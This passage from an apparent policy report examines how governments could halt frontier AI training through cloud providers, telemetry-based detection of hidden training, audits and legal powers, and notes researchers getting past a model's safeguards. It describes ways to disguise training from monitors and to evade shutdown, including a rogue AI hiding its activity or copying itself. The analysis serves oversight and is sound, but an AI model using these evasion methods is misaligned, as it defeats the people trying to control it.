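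Google's rental from SpaceX cost much more per chip. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports a fee of $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, and SpaceX's filing, reproduced in robonomics's *SpaceX*, lists about 110,000 chips. At that rate, Anthropic's $3.1 billion would pay for only about 370,000 chips. The true number could lie anywhere between the two estimates, or outside that range if the mix of chips has changed.

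SpaceX had meanwhile moved its own training next door to Colossus 2. Its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes Grok 5 as training there while Anthropic used capacity at both sites. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports another tenant at Colossus 2, the start-up Reflection AI. After the Google deal but before Anthropic's expansion, robonomics estimated that SpaceX had leased out about 40% of the 550,000 chips there.

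Within two months, a developer with two private clusters had become a supplier to three other developers. An official who had listed Colossus 1 in April as "xAI, own use" would have sent a June order to the right company but named the wrong model. An order to shut down Colossus 1 would have interrupted Claude's users without stopping Grok 5, which was training in another building. Cutting the power at Colossus 2 to stop Grok 5 would also have interrupted other companies' work.

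The change made enforcement easier in one respect, because SpaceX can now stop a run at Colossus 1 by cutting off Anthropic, and Anthropic can still stop its own work there. It also made SpaceX one of the suppliers that a halt must reach to stop Anthropic. This role doesn't look temporary. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the segment containing these rentals earned $7.56 billion in the third quarter, more than the satellite internet business, and *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google would like to rent more.

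Even so, the contracts allow another reversal. Elon Musk said in May that SpaceX, rather than Anthropic, had asked for a short contract term. Under the October terms, either side can give 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could have the chips back between early April and the end of May. Google can leave on the same notice from the start of 2027.

In late May, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX why it had not filed its contracts with Anthropic. SpaceX answered on 1 June that its business was not substantially dependent on them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it told the regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", given the shortage, or used for its own models. An order that only evicted Anthropic from Colossus 1 would therefore free more than 220,000 chips for another frontier developer,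 which might be SpaceX itself. This is another reason to apply a ban to the chips, whoever rents them. The government would also need a register of sites, operators and current users, with a duty to report each change before the new tenant moves in.

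## What can a cloud provider see and switch off?

Officials could use a register of sites and tenants to look up which company to call about a cluster. The company would then have to find the prohibited run, stop it and make sure it didn't start again. Cloud companies are already good at switching off a customer's machines, but they have much less practice at identifying one kind of work on them, and the growth of reinforcement learning is making that harder.

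Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. A securer protects the customer's models and data from theft. During a halt, the provider would have to guard a half-trained model that might sit in storage for months. It could also use its network controls to stop the developer from copying the model to another cloud, although Heim and colleagues intend the role to protect customers, not restrain them. They rate providers' security as adequate against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers.

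As a record keeper, a cloud provider knows who rents which chips and for how long. Officials would need these records to decide where to send their orders and, later, to check whether a training run had continued past the deadline. Record keeping is the easiest role for providers because they already keep most of this information for billing and fraud prevention.

A cloud provider can act as a verifier, checking what customers tell it. If a developer claims after the order that its remaining work is public service and small experiments, the provider would test that claim against its own measurements. A provider can also act as an enforcer, restricting or removing access. It might close the account, turn off one job or reduce the number of chips. However, Heim and colleagues found that providers can't yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

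An enforcer can act on information from others, such as a tip from an intelligence agency. So if a government wants to stop everything a named developer runs, the provider needs good records and a way to shut the work down, but little ability to verify what the work is. Verification becomes important when the order lets some of the developer's work continue, or when it bans frontier training by every customer, including those nobody has named.

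### What shows without reading customer data

Providers generally promise not to look at a customer's code, data or model unless the customer agrees, the law compels them or the cluster needs repair. They can still observe a good deal without looking at any of these. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in 2023 and 2024 that they often collect technical data on how customers use their machines, to run the service better.

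Providers know customers' names, bank accounts and login locations. A determined customer can hide behind a shell company, but few organisations can pay for a frontier cluster, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly. Know-your-customer rules might require this.

Bills show the number and type of chips and how long the customer had them. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and the share of peak speed they reach gives a compute budget. For example, 100,000 H100s rented for 60 days, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at a third of that, could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. The customer can't easily falsify this figure, but it is only an upper limit on training compute, since the same chips could have spent the 60 days answering users'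 questions. To catch a training run split between several providers, Heim and colleagues want each provider to monitor how fast a customer can compute as well as the total.

Power draw, network traffic and chip counters give a better idea of what the machines are doing. Counters are built into the chip and record, for example, how busy its processors and memory are. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier pretraining run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, send data between them in regular patterns and exchange little with the internet. A public chatbot has constant traffic with users, and demand rises and falls over the day. A provider could probably recognise an undisguised pretraining run of this size without special equipment.

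### How well measurements separate training from inference

Training and inference differ physically because training requires extra computation. Inference uses only a forward pass, in which the model processes text and makes a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to the error, and then an optimiser update, which changes those numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

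Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected from ordinary chip counters. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. A program that classified the runs from these readings identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Reading the counters didn't slow the customer's work or expose the customer's data.

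The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. Some disguises mixed training with decoy inference, and others copied the rhythm of cryptocurrency mining. When the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier, the retrained one caught between 43% and 87% of runs that used a disguise it hadn't seen before. When training was spread over several chips, it caught at least 99.6%, because the chips have to exchange data and that traffic is hard to disguise. This is encouraging for a halt, since every frontier run is spread over many chips, but the largest machines in the experiment had only eight chips.

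A small error rate also causes trouble when violations are rare. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of innocent work. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large permitted jobs and five hidden training runs, and the same rate applies to whole jobs. It would get about 30 false alarms and five real ones. That many false alarms would be manageable if each alarm led to a phone call and an inspection, but unacceptable if each one automatically shut the customer down.

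Other researchers have measured electricity from outside the chip, where the machine's operator can't falsify the readings in software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. Training could be disguised, but the four methods they tried slowed it by 28% to 69%.

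In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work that the operator had declared, inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching a program to recognise training. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A provider would therefore have to wait until many chips triggered alarms at once, which should happen during a frontier training run.

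Kimpson also found a serious weakness in the method, which depends on honest recordings of the declared work. When he added about 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor could no longer detect one form of hidden training, and no false alarms on permitted work revealed the tampering. An inspector would need to supervise those recordings and later test the monitor by running known training on the chips. Even that test might miss the tampering, because the corrupted monitor could still recognise undisguised training.

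A meter for the whole site would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, and in small-scale tests, training with this disguise took 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. All the power data were simulated, however, so the results make the method plausible but don't yet show that it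 works at a real site.

Outside probes would add little where an independent cloud company already meters its machines and has no reason to lie. They would be most useful at Google, Meta and SpaceX, which train on their own chips.

### Reinforcement learning looks mostly like inference

None of these four studies lists reinforcement learning among the kinds of training it tested. This is a large gap because most of the computation in a reinforcement learning run is inference, which generates the attempts to be scored.

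*RollPacker* (2025) timed each stage of the work as a 14-billion-parameter model learned on 32 chips. Generating attempts took about 70% of each step, scoring them 5% to 13%, and the actual training 21% to 23%. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) studied Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models. They found that generating attempts used 87% of the energy in the later training of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and they call that part of the work "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

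How easily a provider could spot the remaining part depends on how the developer arranges its chips. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes the main options. Generation and training can take turns on the same chips, so each chip's power use alternates between two patterns. Kimpson's hidden episodes also alternated training with inference, so his method might well detect this arrangement. Alternatively, the developer can run generation and training on separate groups of chips, in which case most of the cluster does only inference.

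The separate arrangement is already in use. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which a small group of machines held and updated the model while a larger group produced the attempts. A classifier that examined one machine at a time would, at best, flag only the small group.

The small group of chips that trains the model may also be hard to identify by its power use. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that energy use will become a more valuable clue as disguises improve, because training needs more computation for the same amount of text. In the Olmo 3 run, however, the training chips drew only 130 to 220 watts each and spent roughly three quarters of their time waiting for something to train on. The chips that generated attempts drew about 600 watts each, so a provider looking for the highest power use would have picked those instead.

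Site-level power meters have a related problem. Kimpson and colleagues' program looks for a power cycle of about a second, but Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) and probably took minutes each to generate. The small training group might still show the faster cycle, but the power draw of the much larger inference group could obscure it.

Network traffic is probably the best remaining clue. After each update, the training machines have to send the updated model to all the machines that generate attempts. In the Mellum2 run this happened after every step. A public service changes its model far less often, so repeated transfers of a whole model from a few machines to many would be suspicious, especially if the receiving machines had little traffic with outside users. Little outside traffic wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, because developers also use inference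 internally to write code, test models and produce data. A developer could also make the transfers smaller by updating only part of the model.

Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers could probably recognise large-scale pretraining and large-scale inference, which is still a reasonable judgement. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become too similar for rules to depend on the difference. Training and inference may already be too similar for an order that bans frontier reinforcement learning but permits inference. The provider could report that a customer was running inference on 200,000 chips, but it would need the developer's records to establish what the inference was for.

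### Ordinary rental and dedicated sites

In ordinary cloud rental, the provider runs the software underneath the customer's programs. It assigns the machines, manages the network and can usually read the chip counters. A customer that rents a whole site may bring its own operating system and management software, leaving the provider to run little more than the building and its equipment. Contracts vary, but the table shows the likely division between provider and customer.

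| | Ordinary cloud rental | Dedicated site with the tenant's software |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours | Exact records for each customer | Size of the site; actual use less certain |
| Power draw | By machine | By building or row of racks, perhaps by rack |
| Network traffic | Inside the cluster and to the outside | Mainly to the outside |
| Chip counters | Read by the provider | Supplied by the tenant, if at all |
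| Code, data and model | Not visible | Not visible |
| Means of stopping work | Suspend the account, machines or network | Disconnect power or outside lines, bar entry |

At a dedicated site, the provider's most important loss is reliable readings from the chip counters. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the software beneath them. A tenant that controls both could send the provider false readings, or replay genuine ones from an earlier period of inference. To rule this out, Rahman and Tajdari would want protected hardware that signs each reading. Until chips have such hardware, the provider has to rely on the site's electricity meters and outside network lines, which are harder to falsify but much less informative.

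The provider can still shut down everything at a dedicated site, because it owns or manages the power distribution and cooling, and its staff can reach the racks. Doing so causes no direct harm to other customers, since none use the site. But it is cruder than suspending an account. If the tenant trains a model and uses the same machines overnight to answer the public's questions, the operator can't stop one without the other. Cutting only the outside network connections would be a poor compromise, because it would take down the public service while a pretraining run, which needs little outside contact, might continue.

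Dedicated sites are therefore suited to a complete shutdown but poorly suited to a selective halt. Under Anthropic Direct, partners would run data centres for a single tenant, so more frontier training may soon take place at such sites. Officials who want to keep the option of a selective halt would do well to agree on access to meters and counters while the sites are still being built.

### Three customers that lost their cloud

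The cloud companies have cut off prominent customers before, though none of the three best-known cases involved AI training. Amazon removed Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that it said encouraged violence, and had concluded that Parler couldn't moderate them. It gave notice on 9 January and suspended the account a little over a day later. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to take Parler back. The site returned on 15 February, five weeks after the suspension, with a smaller hosting company, SkySilk.

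Microsoft suspended email, Teams and other services to Nayara Energy on 22 July 2025, four days after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. Nayara is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. It went to the Delhi High Court and moved its email to an Indian company, Rediff. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July.

The third case shows how little a provider may know about its customer's work. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store large numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review and on 25 September announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company had not looked at the customer's content but had found support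 for parts of the reporting in its own business records, including figures for storage used in the Netherlands.

So billing data can help confirm an allegation, but here journalists had to make it first. Microsoft cut off the services seven weeks after the report. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Still, Microsoft showed that a provider can withdraw particular services while leaving the rest of a customer's account running, which is closer to a selective halt than what Amazon did to Parler.

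All three customers found an alternative or seem to have had one in prospect. A frontier developer that lost its provider would have a harder time, because few companies can offer a comparable cluster, and even moving a website took Parler five weeks. But Parler had one main cloud supplier, while a developer such as Anthropic already has several.

### From the order to a stopped run

There seems to be no public record of a cloud company forcibly disconnecting a frontier training cluster, so the times below are rough estimates based on the past cut-offs and on how clusters work.

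1. The provider's lawyers check the order and its executives decide to comply. This could take a few hours in a declared emergency or several days otherwise. Microsoft acted against Nayara four days after the sanctions.

2. Staff match the order to accounts and machines. For one customer with one large contract, this might take less than an hour. It could take a day or more if the developer rents through subsidiaries or resellers.

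3. Engineers restrict transfers out of the cluster, which takes minutes. If the government wants the unfinished model to stay where it is, they have to do this before the developer hears about the order.

4. The developer saves its work and stops, which takes from a few minutes to an hour. If it refuses, the provider can revoke its access and shut down the machines in minutes. A conventional run stalls almost at once when a few machines disappear, because, as Kimpson and colleagues explain, every training step waits for the slowest chip. The developer's software will usually try to restart on spare machines, so the provider has to withdraw those too.

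5. The provider confirms that power draw and traffic have fallen, which it can see within minutes. An inspector could visit the same day.

The whole process might take from an afternoon to a week, and the legal decision would take up most of that time. A government could shorten it by agreeing the form of the order in advance and rehearsing it with each provider. The technical part could then take an hour or two. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a provider can withdraw rented computing at any stage, whereas a government can't take back a chip it has allowed a company to export.

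After a forced shutdown, a developer would lose only the work done since the last checkpoint, a set of files containing the partly trained model and the information needed to continue. Developers save checkpoints regularly because chips often fail. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings, shows that these saves are visible from outside, because power use drops each time further training of a model pauses for one.

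A developer can move a checkpoint quickly. A checkpoint of a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters might need 16 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser's records, or 32 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would carry that in about 43 minutes, and the model alone, at 2 bytes per parameter, in just over five minutes. The restriction on transfers in step 3 is therefore worthwhile only if it comes early, and it is useless against a developer that already keeps copies with another supplier, as any developer with several suppliers has good reason to do.

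Ordering the checkpoint erased would be much harsher, and it might not work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that inspectors would have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory in a server rack to be sure of removing a checkpoint, and questions whether they could do so on hardware they don't fully understand. Many supporters of a halt also want it to be reversible. Unless governments are willing to destroy a developer's model, a halt has to deny the developer suitable machines everywhere for as long as the order lasts.

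### Stopping training but leaving the service on

The same article suggests slowing the connections between racks instead of shutting the machines down. Technicians would replace the fast network between racks, which carries about 400 gigabytes per second, with ordinary cable limited to about 100 megabytes per second, making the connections 4,000 times slower. Conventional training would then be too slow to be practical because it needs constant exchange between racks, but a model that fits inside one rack could keep answering questions.

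This would hamper reinforcement learning as well. If the training machines had to send the hypothetical model's 4 terabytes through such a cable after each update, every transfer would take about 11 hours, and 500 updates would take about 230 days. The developer could reduce this time by compressing the updates. The main drawback is that technicians would have to rewire thousands of racks and then prevent anyone from reversing the work. Rewiring would also hamper services that spread a very large model across several racks. The method looks better suited to a year-long halt than to a two-week one.

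Governments could instead leave the hardware alone and require developers to report how they use it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published in November, proposes such a plan. Each developer would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and which code, data or model it involved. The developer would then sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. In the paper's example, a company devotes 66% of its compute to improving AI capabilities and 19% to serving customers. After a slowdown, it devotes 20% to capabilities and 51% to customers.

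Their limit would cover much more than a training halt. It also includes experiments, data generation and internal inference that helps with any of this work, so a developer couldn't escape it by calling reinforcement learning "inference". *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives another reason for the wider scope. If governments delay only large training runs, researchers keep finding better methods, and progress may jump when the runs resume. In the newsletter version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the covered work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, though they call this estimate rough.

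Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version isn't robust enough to enforce a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They worry particularly that a company would use compute outside the logged system, or label capability research as something else. They admit that no sharp definition separates capability research from other research. A company could also gradually become too generous in its labelling without anyone deciding to deceive the auditor.

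They believe extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of a developer's total compute, it would be tolerable for a slowdown but a problem for a halt. Final training runs probably used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so a developer that hid 6% could continue such a run at about a quarter of its former speed, or faster. At a quarter of the speed, a two-month run would take eight months.

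Lifland divides the audit into checking that the logged compute did what the developer claims and checking that no other compute exists. Cloud companies could help with the second check because their bills give an independent total. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX reported how many chip-hours they had sold to Anthropic, an auditor could compare the sum with Anthropic's log and ask about any missing hours. The comparison wouldn't expose mislabelled research or an undisclosed supplier. There is no outside bill for Google's own models, so an auditor would need another count, from chip deliveries or from electricity meters that Google doesn't control.

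## Can a government legally order a training run to stop?

No US statute expressly lets an official order a company to stop training an AI model, so a president who wanted a halt now would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls this way against two of Anthropic's finished models. Anthropic obeyed within hours, but the legal basis of the order was doubtful, and export control law would fit a training run even less well.

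### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a warning about this reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

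Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw was. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's attitude (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic considered the flaw minor and later reported that every model it tested, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

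At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report timed at 10:29 that evening, describes the shutdown.

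On 26 June the government let a list of US organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users had it back on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised to let officials test its most capable models before release.

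The case shows how quickly a government can act when it has only one company to deal with. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. The case also shows that a leading developer will obey an order it thinks is wrong, since Anthropic objected in public but complied the same evening. The Next Web (2026) reports that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June.

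This episode is much weaker evidence about whether a government could halt training. The letter covered the use of two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. The Commerce Department addressed it to Anthropic. Fable also disappeared from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Anthropic's models, but no cloud company had to find and shut down a customer's work. Anthropic also had good reasons to settle quickly, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its older models stayed on sale throughout. A developer facing a year without training would have more reason to go to court.

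The government also faced pressure. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while rivals offered similar capabilities. An order that stopped one developer's training run but let its competitors continue would probably meet the same objection within weeks.

### Why export law fits training badly

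Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

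An export normally means sending something abroad, but US rules also cover a "deemed export", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether Anthropic's customers received any technology in this sense. They type prompts and get answers, but don't see the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't alone count as a release.

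Commerce could reply that access might amount to a slow form of release, because foreign companies can question a model many thousands of times and train their own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. According to the essay, this argument is unconvincing because the rules don't treat ordinary compiled software as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also reply, as Rozenshtein notes, that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted whole models, including their harmless answers.

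The letter also cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by a set group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, which is odd because the letter covered foreigners from every country. A second provision, on interim controls for emerging technology, looks more suitable but doesn't settle whether using a model is an export.

A training run has even less to do with exports. If Anthropic trains a model in Indiana and nobody outside the company can use it, no foreigner receives an answer from the model or a copy of it. Even if a court accepted the government's whole theory about Fable, there would be no export to license. Export law could still interfere with a run by stopping a developer from sending an unfinished model to a data centre abroad, or by barring foreign staff from handling the weights. Rozenshtein thinks weights are the clearest fit for export controls because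 they are the technology itself. Barring foreign staff could badly slow a run at a company with many foreign researchers, but American and permanently resident staff could lawfully continue it.

The government would have a procedural advantage in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. A challenger would have to show that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it reasoned poorly. A company can win on such grounds, as Anthropic did in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. In February and March 2026 the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and forbade defence contractors to do business with it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that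 Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that this was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she described the record of the government's evidence as "slim".

The ruling came six months after the first designation. Officials drafting a halt can learn from it that they need a written technical case before they send the order, and that they should treat rival developers alike, since an order against one disfavoured company looks like punishment.

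### Emergency powers, war production and the courts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The government already uses this law to restrict cloud services to Russia, and it would be a strong tool against a foreign developer renting American chips. It fits poorly when an American company trains on an American cloud, because both the threat and the property are domestic. Congress also excluded "informational materials" from the law, and according to a Harvard Law Review essay, models and their answers may count as such materials.

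The Defense Production Act of 1950 has more useful wording, because it lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities as needed for national defence. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act allow directives that forbid a company to use a facility for a particular purpose. President Biden relied on the act in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. The act also protects companies from being sued for damages for complying, which would be very valuable to a cloud provider that had to break a contract with a customer.

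The US government has used allocation powers to shut down an industry before. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to stop work, under a wartime law whose wording the Defense Production Act of 1950 largely repeats. The mines stayed closed until 1945, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Company* that the government owed their owners no compensation. But the order was meant to free miners and equipment for copper and other metals that the war effort needed, and allocation powers exist to deal with such shortages. A president who said that the armed forces needed the chips could use these powers in much the same way. A judge might well object if the president's reason was that the next model was too dangerous to build, because that would be using a law about scarce supplies to ban a product.

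The Supreme Court has stopped a president who acted without a statute authorizing the action. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court ended the seizure nearly eight weeks later, on 2 June, which was quick by legal standards. A legally weak order to stop a training run might therefore last long enough for a two-week halt, but probably not for a two-year one.

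The government could instead ask a court to order a halt. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day, without hearing the other side. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the judge can extend it only once, for the same period, unless the other side agrees. The government also has to show that the company is probably breaking some law. In 1979 it quickly won an order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about hydrogen bomb design, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts such information. No equivalent law restricts training a model. If a developer's AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, a judge might order the developer to stop using them, but would need persuading to stop the training of their successor.

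### The rules for cloud companies concern foreign customers

The US government has spent several years trying to regulate cloud providers, mainly to stop China from renting chips it isn't allowed to buy. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the law firm Blank Rome. The rule would also have let Commerce restrict access for particular foreigners or countries. The legislation database AGORA lists it as proposed but not finalised. Biden's order on AI, one of the two executive orders behind the rule, has been revoked.

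The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not then treat providing cloud computing as an export. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the idea but warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

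In June, two members of the House proposed a milder bill that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill would do little if a provider chose not to report a customer it wanted to keep.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule limiting remote access to advanced AI chips and servers from certain countries, without waiting for Congress to legislate, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg. To comply, providers will presumably need to know more about their customers. A provider could object that BIS is claiming a power that the House thought it had to create by statute. The Senate may yet remove this doubt about BIS's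 authority. On 3 December, the Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed including a group of bills on chip sales to China in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That could help the remote-access bill if the final package includes it.

All these measures apply only to foreign customers. They could let BIS order Oracle to stop serving ByteDance, but they would give it no power to make Oracle stop serving OpenAI. They would still help with a domestic halt, because a provider that already has the staff and records to screen foreign customers could use them to carry it out. Congress could also extend an existing system to domestic customers more quickly than it could create a new one.

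### Can the law make a cloud company watch its customers?

Requiring cloud companies to monitor training raises a constitutional objection. The Fourth Amendment protects people and companies from unreasonable searches by the government. Amazon can still read its own chip counters to find a fault, but if a law requires it to read them and report suspicious patterns, a court may treat Amazon as an agent of the government. The Supreme Court took this approach in a 1989 case about federal rules that required railways to test some employees for drugs. It ruled that the tests were searches but found them reasonable.

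The objection is weak for customer names and bills. In the 1970s the Supreme Court upheld laws that made banks keep and report records, and it held that customers have no protected interest in records that belong to the bank. A KYC rule for very large clusters would closely resemble those laws. But in 2015 the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to ask a neutral official to review the demand before they faced punishment. A KYC rule should therefore give a cloud company a quick way to challenge a request.

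Power readings and chip counters are harder to classify. They belong to the provider, like billing records, but they would be collected to find out what a customer is doing inside a rented machine. A standing duty to inspect customers' code, data or models would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge. This complicates enforcement, because the government would have the most difficulty making a cloud company collect the evidence that would best distinguish reinforcement learning from inference.

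Officials can get a warrant when they have grounds to suspect a particular customer. Congress could also make consent to inspection a condition of renting a cluster above a certain size, much as it does for licensed businesses such as gun dealers. Neither approach would help if officials wanted providers to search all their customers secretly for signs of training, as a ban covering unnamed developers might require.

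### Cutting the power

If every other method failed, officials might consider cutting off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could do this to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts, and disconnection from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop".

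Their study arranges the possible responses in six steps, from the most precise to the crudest. It covers sites that serve models to users, not training. Serving needs much less compute, so a rogue system could run at many small sites that are hard to find, and it might resist being switched off. An ordinary training run takes place at a few very large sites and has human managers whom a court can punish. The first three columns below summarise the six steps, and the last applies them to a training run.

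| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail against a rogue system | Against a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Easy if the developer declares the run; hard if it disguises the run as inference |
| 2. Disconnect from the network or revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about | A provider can close the account, but the developer may have other suppliers |
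| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other machines | The developer can stop the run and keep a checkpoint |
| 4. Shut down the site | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Effective at a known site, but permitted work stops too |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet and data-centre companies | Officials must reach many firms, with unsuitable or untested legal powers | Of little use, since pretraining needs little outside contact |
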